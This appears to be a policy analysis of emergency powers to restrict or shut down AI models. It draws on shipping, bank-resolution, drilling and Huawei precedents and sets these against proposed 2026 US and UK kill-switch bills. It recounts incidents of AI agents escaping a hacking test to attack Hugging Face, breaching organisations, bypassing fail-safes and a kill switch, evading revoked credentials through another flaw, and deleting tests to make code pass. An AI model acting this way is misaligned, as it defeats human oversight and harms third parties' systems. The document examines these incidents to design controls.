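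The beaching did damage. About 100 containers went into the bay, and the oil killed or injured more than 3,000 seabirds. But the ship lost only about 300 tonnes of oil, half of it before she reached Lyme Bay, and none of the lost containers held dangerous goods. Salvors pumped out most of the remaining fuel. Law concludes that the overall impact was smaller than first feared. Nobody can prove what would have happened if the tow had continued, but ITOPF, which advises on oil spills, considers the decision to beach the ship key to the success of the response in *MSC NAPOLI, United Kingdom, 2007*. An official dealing with an AI agent spreading through a cloud service might face a similar choice between disrupting every customer at once and letting the agent continue while engineers looked for a less disruptive solution.

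The salvage took 924 days and cost £120 million, according to *Tenth anniversary of the MSC Napoli shipwreck disaster*. Schedule 3A divides such costs according to who caused them and whether the official acted reasonably. A jetty owner who has to accept a ship can recover the cost from the shipowner. The government pays compensation only if the action was not reasonably necessary or caused loss that its purpose could not justify. A court deciding this must consider how serious the risk was, how likely the action was to work and how much loss it caused. The government therefore doesn't automatically owe compensation when an official acts reasonably on a false alarm.

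An inquiry in Devon objected that under these rules harbours could be ordered to take in a ship and still have to bear the expense, according to Maritime Journal's *Napoli Inquiry report commands respect*. The Schedule's wording helps explain the objection, since the right to recover costs covers directions to people in control of coastal land but not directions given to a harbour authority as such. An AI statute could avoid this problem by letting every third party recover its costs, including a cloud company that has to switch off its machines because of someone else's model.

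### Failing banks

In September 2007, customers of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, began queuing to withdraw their savings after news that the Bank of England was lending the bank emergency money. The government stopped the run by guaranteeing deposits, but it had no quick way to transfer the bank to a new owner without the shareholders' consent, and ordinary insolvency would have frozen customers' accounts. The government spent five months looking for a private buyer.

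In February 2008 Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act in three days, and the Treasury nationalised Northern Rock immediately afterwards. The Act's transfer powers lasted only a year. The Treasury used them again that autumn, for the lender Bradford & Bingley and for deposits at the British subsidiaries of two Icelandic banks. The Banking Act 2009 introduced a permanent regime just as the temporary powers expired, so Parliament had a year of practical experience to draw on.

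Under the current version of the 2009 Act, officials can use the main powers only if four conditions hold:

- the bank is failing or likely to fail;
- nothing else is reasonably likely to rescue it in time;
- using the power is necessary in the public interest, judged against objectives such as financial stability and the protection of depositors;
- ordinary insolvency would not meet those objectives as well.

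The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, decides whether the first condition is met. The Bank decides the other three after consulting the Treasury. It can then sell the failing bank, move its business to a temporary "bridge bank" or make its creditors absorb losses. Only the Treasury can nationalise it. The second condition would apply well to AI because it requires officials to judge whether the company can still solve the problem itself in the time left.

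The Bank of England can act over a weekend because much of the work happens years earlier. Banks write recovery plans and supply detailed information about their business, and the Bank prepares a plan for the failure of each one. If a bank's structure would get in the way of that plan, the Bank can direct it to remove the obstacle while it is still healthy. A similar power would let an AI regulator order a developer to fix an inadequate shutdown plan before anything goes wrong.

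A run on Silicon Valley Bank UK tested these arrangements in March 2023. The bank's American parent collapsed on Friday 10 March, and customers of the British subsidiary, many of them technology companies, rushed to withdraw their money. That evening the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency, as it had planned for a bank of that size. Many companies had far more in their accounts than the £85,000 that deposit insurance covered, and they warned they would be unable to pay their staff.

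Officials spent the weekend looking for a buyer. Early on Monday morning the Bank used its powers under the 2009 Act to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The subsidiary held deposits of about £6.7 billion, and the sale used no taxpayers' money. The Act also lets the Treasury change the law by order during a rescue. The Treasury used this power to exempt HSBC from parts of the rules that separate everyday banking from riskier business, so that HSBC could supply its new subsidiary with cash.

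Officials therefore did not carry out the prepared plan. Preparation still mattered, because they already had the legal power to transfer the shares, information about the bank and a procedure both sides understood. They were also lucky that a large bank wanted to buy. In 2025 Parliament added a way to recapitalise a small failing bank with money from the banking industry if no buyer is ready to do so.

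Shareholders can lose everything under this regime. Creditors' main safeguard is a rule that none should end up worse off than in an insolvency, which an independent valuer checks afterwards. Northern Rock's shareholders received nothing under the 2008 Act, because the valuer of their shares had to assume that the state had withdrawn its support. They challenged that rule in the English courts and the European Court of Human Rights, and lost. A developer's claim for profits lost during a shutdown raises a similar question, because a model that nobody can safely run may be worth very little.

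### The drilling moratorium after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a spill that lasted nearly three months. American law already let the Interior Department suspend offshore operations that threatened serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order also stopped work on 33 wells that had permits.

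Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied boats to the rigs, sued with other companies. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. He accepted that the department could suspend drilling but found that it had probably acted arbitrarily, because its safety report did not explain why a failure on one rig made all the others an immediate threat. The report also did not justify the 500-foot line or show why the department had chosen a six-month moratorium.

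The report's summary implied that experts from the National Academy of Engineering had endorsed the moratorium, but the draft they reviewed had proposed a narrower pause. Several of the experts objected publicly. The department's inspector general later traced the misleading impression to edits by White House staff.

Feldman's criticism of the reasons given for the order was stronger than his suggestion that one accident is little evidence about other rigs. A regulator that doesn't know why a safety device failed can reasonably worry about every rig that uses a similar one. But it has to explain that argument and give its evidence, especially when the order covers companies that have had no accident.

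On 12 July, Salazar issued a second order, which defined the rigs it covered by their equipment instead of by water depth. His main reasons were doubts about drilling safety, the industry's poor ability to contain a blowout, and a shortage of spill-response equipment because so much was in use at the existing spill. The order stopped much the same drilling as the first, and he lifted it in October. Feldman later held the department in contempt for defying his ruling, but an appeal court reversed him in 2012 because the injunction had blocked only the first order.

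After the Hugging Face attack, a government might have wanted to stop every developer from running cyber evaluations. It could have made a good case for this once Anthropic had found three breaches of its own. Before then, with only OpenAI's incident as evidence, it would have needed to explain which features other companies' tests shared with OpenAI's, or limit the order to OpenAI.

### Huawei and designated vendor directions

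British telecoms companies had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei since the mid-2000s. In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and limit its share elsewhere. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July ministers announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove existing equipment by the end of 2027.

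Ministers made this announcement before they had a statutory power to enforce it. The Telecommunications (Security) Act gave them one in November 2021. It lets the Secretary of State designate a supplier and then give telecoms companies "designated vendor directions" about using its products. Each direction must be necessary in the interests of national security, and its requirements must be proportionate. The minister must consult the companies and give reasons, unless doing so would be impracticable or harm national security. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of its turnover.

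In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and sent directions to 35 companies. These immediately banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks but kept the 2027 deadline for removing existing equipment. Operators had warned that a faster removal could leave customers without a signal. The government also postponed the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the network core, from January to December 2023, to avoid outages. It had estimated in 2020 that its measures would cost the industry up to £2 billion, but the Act offers no compensation.

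Phased withdrawal makes more sense for a model that many organisations have built into their work, and that has shown a serious fault without yet causing a disaster, than for an agent that is attacking a hospital. Even for such a model, the timetable could be much shorter than seven years. A direction could stop new uses at once and give existing users, such as hospitals, a few weeks to replace the model. The Huawei directions bind the British companies that use the equipment, not Huawei itself, so a government could adapt them for cases where it has no practical means of punishing a foreign developer.

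### What a drafter can take from each power

In the second column, "failure" means the event or danger that led legislators or ministers to want the power.

| Power | Before or after the failure? | Who decides | Prior planning | Compensation | Reasons and scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime directions (UK) | After: enacted in 1971, four years after the Torrey Canyon; widened in 1997 and 2003 | One official, under powers delegated by ministers | Regular exercises; possible refuges assessed in advance | From the government for unnecessary or unjustified loss; from the shipowner for a jetty owner's costs | Each direction must be necessary to reduce the risk from a particular ship |
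| Bank resolution (UK) | After: a temporary Act five months after the run on Northern Rock, and a permanent one in 2009 | Bank of England; Treasury for nationalisation | A plan for each bank, and a power to remove obstacles early | Creditors should do no worse than in insolvency | Four conditions, applied to one bank |
| Drilling suspension (US) | Before: the power was decades old in 2010 | Interior Secretary | Officials wrote the safety report in about a month, during the spill | None from the government for the companies' lost business | The first order covered more than its reasons supported; the second gave better reasons for similar scope |
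| Designated vendor directions (UK) | After ministers decided to remove Huawei, but before any publicly proven attack through its equipment | Secretary of State | Consultation and years of notice | None | New equipment banned at once; removal spread over years to avoid outages |

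## How to define the incident that sets the power off

A statute's trigger must specify which facts let an official act and how sure of them the official must be. This matters more for AI than for shipping. A British maritime official can step in once a ship has had an accident, and people rarely argue about what counts as one, but AI systems out of control are much less familiar. By December 2026, legislators in Washington and Westminster had four proposals before them, none yet law, and the triggers were very different.

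### The four proposals

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

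Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day, as H.R. 9925. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict models, and it would require developers to report incidents and submit to audits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on some of these subjects. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would keep stricter state laws, but a week later there was still no text of that version.

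Anthropic wrote the third proposal, the draft AEGIS Act, and showed it privately to members of Congress. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October, and critics objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised changes, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In early November, the law firm Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

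In Britain, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister shut down data centres and AI systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it in the Commons, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took it up in the Lords. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported Sobel's version. The government has rejected the idea.

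### Which developers are covered

Even a well-chosen trigger has no effect on a developer the law does not cover. The table's AEGIS figures come from the framework that Anthropic published in June as the basis for its draft, as reported by Quartz (2026) and Baker Botts.

| Proposal | Size of model | Type of company |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Offers the model to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
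| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 computing operations in training | Any company that has trained such a model or begun to |
| AEGIS draft | More than 10^25 operations | Earns over $500 million a year from AI, or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| UK amendment | No threshold reported | Operators of data centres in the UK |

A well-funded start-up that trains an enormous model and sells nothing would be subject to emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act but not under the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests determine only which companies must also publish safety plans and undergo audits. Revenue is a poor guide to who should be subject to an emergency power, because a model can escape before it earns any money.

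The Kill Switch Act's revenue test also has a drafting problem. It counts what the company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a single model, the test would exclude every model in the year of its release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, so Sol had earned nothing in 2025. A court might read the phrase to cover a company's AI models as a group, but writing that into the bill would be safer.

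Size thresholds go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. The Kill Switch Act would make Homeland Security revise its definitions of covered companies and models within 90 days of enactment, then every year. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold to exempt harmless models, but not lower it to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing.

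### Conduct, harm and risk

The Kill Switch Act relies mainly on the conduct of the system. Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which includes a model:

- sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

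The bill calls the last of these a "loss-of-control scenario". Its examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions, gets unauthorised access to its own weights, or disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context".

A trigger based on a model's conduct lets an official act before anyone is hurt. Activity logs can often prove conduct, such as disabling a monitor, but they are much less likely to show what the model intended. The bill's references to goals and intentions invite an argument about the model's psychology during an emergency, and drafters could remove them without losing the bill's more useful examples.

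The Kill Switch Act also has a trigger based on harm, which applies when conduct that the developer or operator did not intend has caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Such harm is easier to prove than an intention, and this clause would catch dangerous behaviour that the drafters had not thought of. On its own it would come too late, but here it is a backstop to the conduct triggers.

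Under the FRONTIER Act, the power depends on the risk of future harm. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

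The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would object that this makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless. It is also unclear whether the requirement for a "single incident" would be met if thousands of agents each did modest damage to a different company. A drafter could settle both questions by stating a period within which the harm must be likely and by counting related events as one incident.

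The AEGIS draft uses the same figures. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who says the department would also have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

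According to Computer Weekly, the British amendment would let a minister act on a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. The article mentions no numerical threshold. Its examples of such risks range from hostile states misusing AI to the development of a superintelligence, so the power would extend well beyond loss of control. This breadth would let a minister respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but a data centre operator would struggle to predict when the minister might use the power.

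### The source of the billion-dollar threshold

The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion come from California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act copies much of that law's definition of catastrophic risk word for word, and Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft also borrows language from California law.

SB 53 uses the definition differently, to set which risks a large developer must assess and plan for, and a high threshold keeps that planning focused on the worst cases. A developer can plan for a billion-dollar disaster without proving that one is coming, but an official who wants to stop a model under the FRONTIER Act would have to justify the same figure during the incident, when she might not know which systems the model had reached.

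AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Officials cannot use SB 53 or the RAISE Act to stop a model, although California's attorney general can sue for penalties. A state court might be able to halt a model under its general power to grant injunctions. Calvin argues that Anthropic's draft would rule this out where the reason for acting is a catastrophic risk.

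SB 53 also counts a loss of control as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so developers could disagree about whether a brief escape from a test environment qualifies.

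### The 2026 incidents under each trigger

The table applies the American triggers to the main events of 2026. No agency or court has interpreted these clauses, so the entries are judgments based on public accounts. The account of the unresponsive agent comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed several fail-safes and someone had to stop it manually. The British amendment has no column because its reported trigger is too general to apply.

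| Incident | Conduct (Kill Switch Act) | Harm: 10 deaths or $100 million (Kill Switch Act) | Risk: over 50 casualties or $1 billion (FRONTIER Act and AEGIS draft) | Loss of control to report (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations (April) | Doubtful: it happened in tests, and Anthropic had told the models to break in | No | Unlikely | Arguable |
| OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems (May) | Depends on whether the agents were in a test | No | Unlikely | Probably |
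| Researchers bypass Fable 5's safeguards (June) | No: misuse | No | Only with proof of serious help towards a cyber weapon | No |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | Yes, but for the exclusion of tests | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in an AISI test (reported in August) | Probably excluded as a test | No | Unlikely | Arguable: AISI was running the model |
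| OpenAI agent does not respond to a kill switch | Yes, if it happened outside a test | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Attackers use AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions (November) | No: misuse | No | Too little known | No |

None of these incidents is known to have caused deaths or losses large enough to meet the harm trigger. A statute that relied on harm alone therefore could not have been used in a year when AI agents repeatedly broke into real organisations' systems.

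The risk trigger could have applied to the Hugging Face incident, but an official would have had to rely on what the agents might do next. The agents had administrator-level access to parts of a platform from which many companies download models and data. The official could have argued that malicious code planted there might spread to thousands of users and cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could have answered that the agents had copied four private code repositories and that their activity seemed to be tapering off. The Commerce Secretary might have found the official's argument sufficient for a temporary order, but a judge applying the AEGIS draft probably would not have, because the draft requires the harm to be imminent.

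### Why the Kill Switch Act might not cover Hugging Face

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu called the disclosure the bill's "immediate catalyst". But Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast both point out that the attack might not have triggered the proposed power, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test and a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

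The drafters do not seem to have written the exclusion with Hugging Face in mind. The bill's text is stamped 13 July, the last day of the attack and eight days before OpenAI told the public about it.

A good reason to exclude tests from the definition is that counting them would discourage developers from testing. A tester may spend weeks trying to provoke a model into resisting shutdown, so that the developer can fix the problem before release. If each success counted as an incident, the company would have to report it to Homeland Security and could receive an order to shut the model down.

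The government could argue that the Hugging Face attack was no longer part of a test. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment", and the agents had left that environment when they reached the internet. But the exclusion for red-teaming also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation ran throughout the attack and that the agents were still trying to do well in it. The government has the better argument, since another company's servers are hardly a controlled environment, but it shouldn't have to win in court before it can use an emergency power.

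The bill also may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties, but the text is less clear. It defines a "covered technology" as any AI system above the cost threshold, and the requirement to offer it to third parties appears in the definition of a covered company. OpenAI might therefore qualify because of its released models and then have to obey an order about an unreleased one. But the definition of a company refers back to "such technology", so OpenAI could argue that the runaway model must itself be one it offers to third parties.

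Homeland Security could resolve the second doubt through its power to revise the definitions of covered companies and models. It could not revise the definition of an incident, so Congress would need to fix the testing exclusion. Congress could apply the exclusion only while a model's actions stay within systems that the tester owns or has permission to use. This would still exempt a model that resisted shutdown in a sealed laboratory, but not the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three breaches or the AISI incident, because in each of them a model acted without permission on someone else's systems.

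The FRONTIER Act has a much smaller gap. Its emergency power covers development and internal use and has no general exclusion for tests. The only exclusion for tests is in its reporting rules, which don't count a model's deception of its developer if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so deception during the test could still have been reportable.

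### How sure the official should be

The Kill Switch Act requires only that Homeland Security "determines" that an incident has occurred and does not state how strong the evidence must be. Under the FRONTIER Act, a preliminary determination would be enough for a temporary order, but a longer order would need a written finding with reasons. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", the same modest standard that applies to urgent nuclear orders in the United States. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question under the AEGIS draft "without deference" to the Commerce Department.

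A simple calculation helps show how certain an official should be before issuing an order. Suppose she thinks a model will cause a loss L with probability p. If she does nothing, the expected loss is pL. An order costs C whether or not the danger is real and would avert a fraction a of the loss, so the expected total cost with an order is C + p(1 − a)L.

The order is worth making when C + p(1 − a)L is less than pL, which simplifies to C < apL. The break-even probability is therefore:

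p = C / (aL)

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. To compare deaths with money, an official would have to put a value on a life. The Kill Switch Act's harm threshold implies about $10 million per death.

| Order | Cost (C) | Loss feared (L) | Share averted (a) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one internal test | $10 million | $1 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Withdraw a widely used model | $400 million | $1 billion | 50% | 80% |
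| Withdraw the same model when the feared loss is larger | $400 million | $20 billion | 50% | 4% |
| Stop the test after the model has copied itself elsewhere | $10 million | $1 billion | 2% | 50% |

The law should require stronger evidence for orders that would themselves do more harm. If it always required the official to think disaster more likely than not, she could not stop the internal test until the probability passed 50%, although stopping it would be worthwhile at anything above 2%. She could also withdraw the widely used model at 60%, when she should wait for 80%. A statute might therefore allow a brief halt to a test on reasonable suspicion but require stronger evidence before officials withdraw a service that hospitals use.

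The formula can mislead an official because it requires a probability that nobody can measure after so few incidents, and because it is very sensitive to the feared loss, L. An official who imagines human extinction can make L so large that almost any suspicion justifies almost any order. She should therefore have to explain, with evidence, how this AI model could cause that loss.

The probability that an incident has happened is also different from p. OpenAI's logs could prove that an agent had escaped even though the chance of it causing $1 billion in damage was still tiny. The Kill Switch Act requires a finding about the incident, and the likely damage matters when deciding whether an order is proportionate. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding about the damage. A drafter who writes "reasonable grounds to believe" therefore has to specify whether the official's belief must be about the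 incident or the damage.

An order may also do the least good in the worst cases. A model capable of causing a $20 billion disaster may be better at copying itself beyond the developer's reach. Multiplying the average loss by the average share of it that an order would avert would then overstate the benefit of acting. The official needs to estimate the averted loss separately for each plausible course of events.

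The formula also applies only to a final decision, but the official could wait a day for more evidence or make a short order and review it. Waiting makes sense if the model is contained and engineers are about to find out what happened. It is dangerous if the model is spreading, because the share of the loss an order can avert shrinks every hour. A short order is often a good compromise, since it limits the harm the order itself can do and gives investigators time.

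The AEGIS draft makes only part of this calculation explicit. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider C, the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft does not also tell her to consider the harm from leaving the model running. His criticism is slightly too strong, because she could not reach this stage without first finding a risk of catastrophe. But a statute that lists the harm from issuing an order should also list the harm from not issuing one.

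Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That test would be more practical than the one in the leaked draft, because officials can examine a model's capabilities and safeguards before any sign of imminent disaster.

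### How a trigger can go wrong

A trigger can come too late even if it does not require harm to have occurred. It may be impossible to prove a risk of $1 billion in damage until a model has already reached the systems it could damage, and by then an order to its developer may achieve little. A high threshold does more harm if the statute also rules out other ways to intervene. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Secretary could not show that the risk reached $1 billion, no other agency could act on the same grounds.

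The Kill Switch Act's conduct trigger, by contrast, is too broad. If a programmer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, it has arguably pursued a goal that its developer did not intend. The bill counts that as a loss-of-control scenario, however little harm results. Judging by the OECD monitor's count, Homeland Security could receive reports of such behaviour every day. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials could not shut down a company over a deleted test. But they could still intervene far more often than the bill's sponsors probably expect, and they might overlook serious reports among the trivial ones.

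A trigger can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. The Kill Switch Act uses the same definition for incidents companies must report and incidents that allow the government to issue an order, so a company that files a report would be supplying the main finding needed to shut down its own model. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company "becomes aware" of the incident, so a company that monitors its models less closely would have less to report. Anthropic found its three breaches through a voluntary review, which a company facing the Kill Switch Act might decide not to conduct.

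The FRONTIER Act handles this better by setting separate triggers for reports and orders. Developers would have to report any loss of control, but the Secretary could issue an order only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. A report would then alert the government without automatically exposing the company to an order. But the threshold for an order is much higher than the threshold for a report. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, the Secretary would have a report of a serious loss of control and might still be unable to issue an order.

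An intermediate trigger could fill that gap. An official could give a short, limited direction if she had reasonable grounds to believe that a model had acted without permission on someone else's systems, or had disabled a monitoring or shutdown mechanism outside a contained test. The developer could avoid the direction by showing that it had already stopped the model and could keep it stopped. Longer or more disruptive directions would require evidence of a larger probable loss. The developer would have to prove containment because it has the logs and the engineers, much as a drug company has to give the FDA enough information to judge a trial's risk.

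Under this trigger, Anthropic would probably have avoided a direction in July 2026, because it halted its cyber evaluations at the first suspicious transcripts. An official could have directed OpenAI on 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI had already begun stopping its tests, but it could not have shown that the models were contained, since nine days later it found another version to shut down.

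## What may be ordered and whether the order would work

If an official had decided to direct OpenAI on 20 July 2026, she would have had to choose what to order. A complete shutdown, the obvious choice, can do more harm than the danger justifies, and a developer can shut down only what it knows it is running. A statute can also let officials order milder measures, and can require developers to be ready to carry out each one.

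### Eight measures

The text of the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives calls its range of measures a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". O'Brien, Ee and Williams had used "deployment corrections" in a 2023 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, to describe what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The table adds suspending training, which the bill doesn't mention by name. Its times are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared.

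| Measure | Who must act | How soon it could take effect | Cost to people who depend on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records and weights | Developer, and any cloud company or outside tester that holds records | Hours | None |
| Restrict users | Developer, or a company that resells access | Minutes for a known account | Loss of service for those users only |
| Cut computing power | Developer or cloud company | Minutes to hours | Slower service |
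| Disable a capability | Developer | Minutes to remove a tool such as web access; weeks to train a new filter | Loss of that function, and some harmless requests refused |
| Return to an earlier model | Developer, then customers who have to check their own software | Hours if the earlier model is still running, otherwise days | Worse or different results |
| Suspend training | Developer | Hours | None at first; new models arrive later |
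| Suspend service | Developer, and cloud companies that resell the model | Hours | Loss of service until the suspension ends |
| Shut down every copy | Developer, cloud companies, testers and anyone else with a copy | Hours for known copies; about ten days in OpenAI's case | Loss of service, possibly for good |

Every other measure should come with a duty to preserve evidence, because nobody can investigate the incident or review the order without it. The Kill Switch Act requires a company that receives any order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation. The company therefore can't comply by deleting the model, and officials can reverse a mistaken shutdown. But this duty begins only with the order, and companies often delete old logs on a schedule. Starting the duty when the company learns of the incident would be safer.

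Restricting users is mainly a remedy for misuse. After an incident, the Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a company to suspend any account or pattern of use that the department identified as risking another incident or a breach of the law or the company's terms of service. A breach of those terms may have nothing to do with loss of control, so a drafter should limit this measure to accounts connected with the incident.

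Cutting computing power slows a model without shutting it off for everyone. This could give an official a few hours to find out what is happening, though an agent with administrator access can do a lot of damage even when slowed.

Removing a capability can fail if the agents find another route to it, as OpenAI's own attempt shows. According to OpenAI, after the takeover of an internal package server, which supplied its agents with approved software, it took the server offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day it had also blocked the flaws it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents began using a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same software to reach the internet.

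A developer can keep a service running by returning to an earlier model, but that model may have the same fault. Anthropic's three breaches involved three different models.

The Kill Switch Act should list a halt to training among the actions that may be ordered, because a model can learn bad habits during training. According to OpenAI's report, the research agents that built a new message board in July had been trained while agents could use an earlier board and reach the internet. Suspending that training in May might have prevented some of what followed. Under the bill, an order "may include" the listed actions, which leaves room for a halt to training, but a developer would have less to argue about if the bill named it.

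The order of the measures is only a rough guide to how disruptive they are. In July nobody outside OpenAI depended on the internal research model, so shutting it down would not have disrupted the public. Moving OpenAI's customers from GPT-5.6 Sol to an earlier model, which sounds milder, would have disrupted their work and left the agents running. A statute should therefore let an official go directly to the least disruptive measure that would work, without first trying every measure ranked as milder.

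### Orders to data centres

The Commons version of the British amendment, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, offers much less choice. It would allow regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that a data centre has "used or deployed". It doesn't mention slowing a model, disabling a capability or going back to an earlier version.

The regulations would have to make operators of AI data centres install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give the minister a secure way to contact them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

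The secure channel is a sensible addition. A forged shutdown order would be an effective attack on a country's hospitals or banks, and the agents in July were good at stealing credentials. Under the government's own Bill, a minister can send a direction by email. If an agent might already be inside the operator's network, the operator needs another way to check that the message is genuine.

The conditions for restarting are less well designed, because they apply to the data centre rather than the model. A developer could move its model to another building while the data centre's other customers waited for the operator to finish its review. The operator also couldn't fix the model, because it usually knows which customer rents which machines but can't see what the customer is running on them. It would be better to require the developer to meet the conditions before it runs the model again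 anywhere.

An operator can cut either the machines' power or their network connection. Cutting the network connection would often be better, because it isolates an agent while preserving the contents of the machines' memory, which may help investigators. It could also avoid affecting other customers' machines. The amendment should mention disconnection explicitly.

The amendment's definition of "used or deployed" causes a bigger problem. An AI system counts only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The emergency must involve such a system, so the amendment would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a British laboratory, unless a deployed model had also contributed to the emergency.

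### The duty to keep a working off switch

A shutdown order works only if the developer can carry it out. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says no law currently requires developers of the most powerful systems to maintain that ability. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The department would also have to consider requiring the graduated measures, but could decide against them.

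OpenAI seems to be working on this already. It told two House Democrats that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Automation would make a shutdown faster, but in July OpenAI's main difficulty was finding everything it had to stop. The bill doesn't require a list of running copies and their locations. Without one, a company could trigger a shutdown and miss a copy.

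The bill does require a check on compliance. A company that receives an order must notify the model's users as far as practicable and confirm to Homeland Security that it has complied. The department must then verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic review. In late July, OpenAI's staff reported a complete shutdown but had missed one version. An inspector comparing the report with records of computer use might have found that version sooner.

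But this verification comes only after an order, when a broken switch is most dangerous. The bill doesn't expressly require a company to show beforehand that its switch works, although officials could investigate and demand documents. The British amendment's regular exercises would be a better test if they applied to developers as well as data centres.

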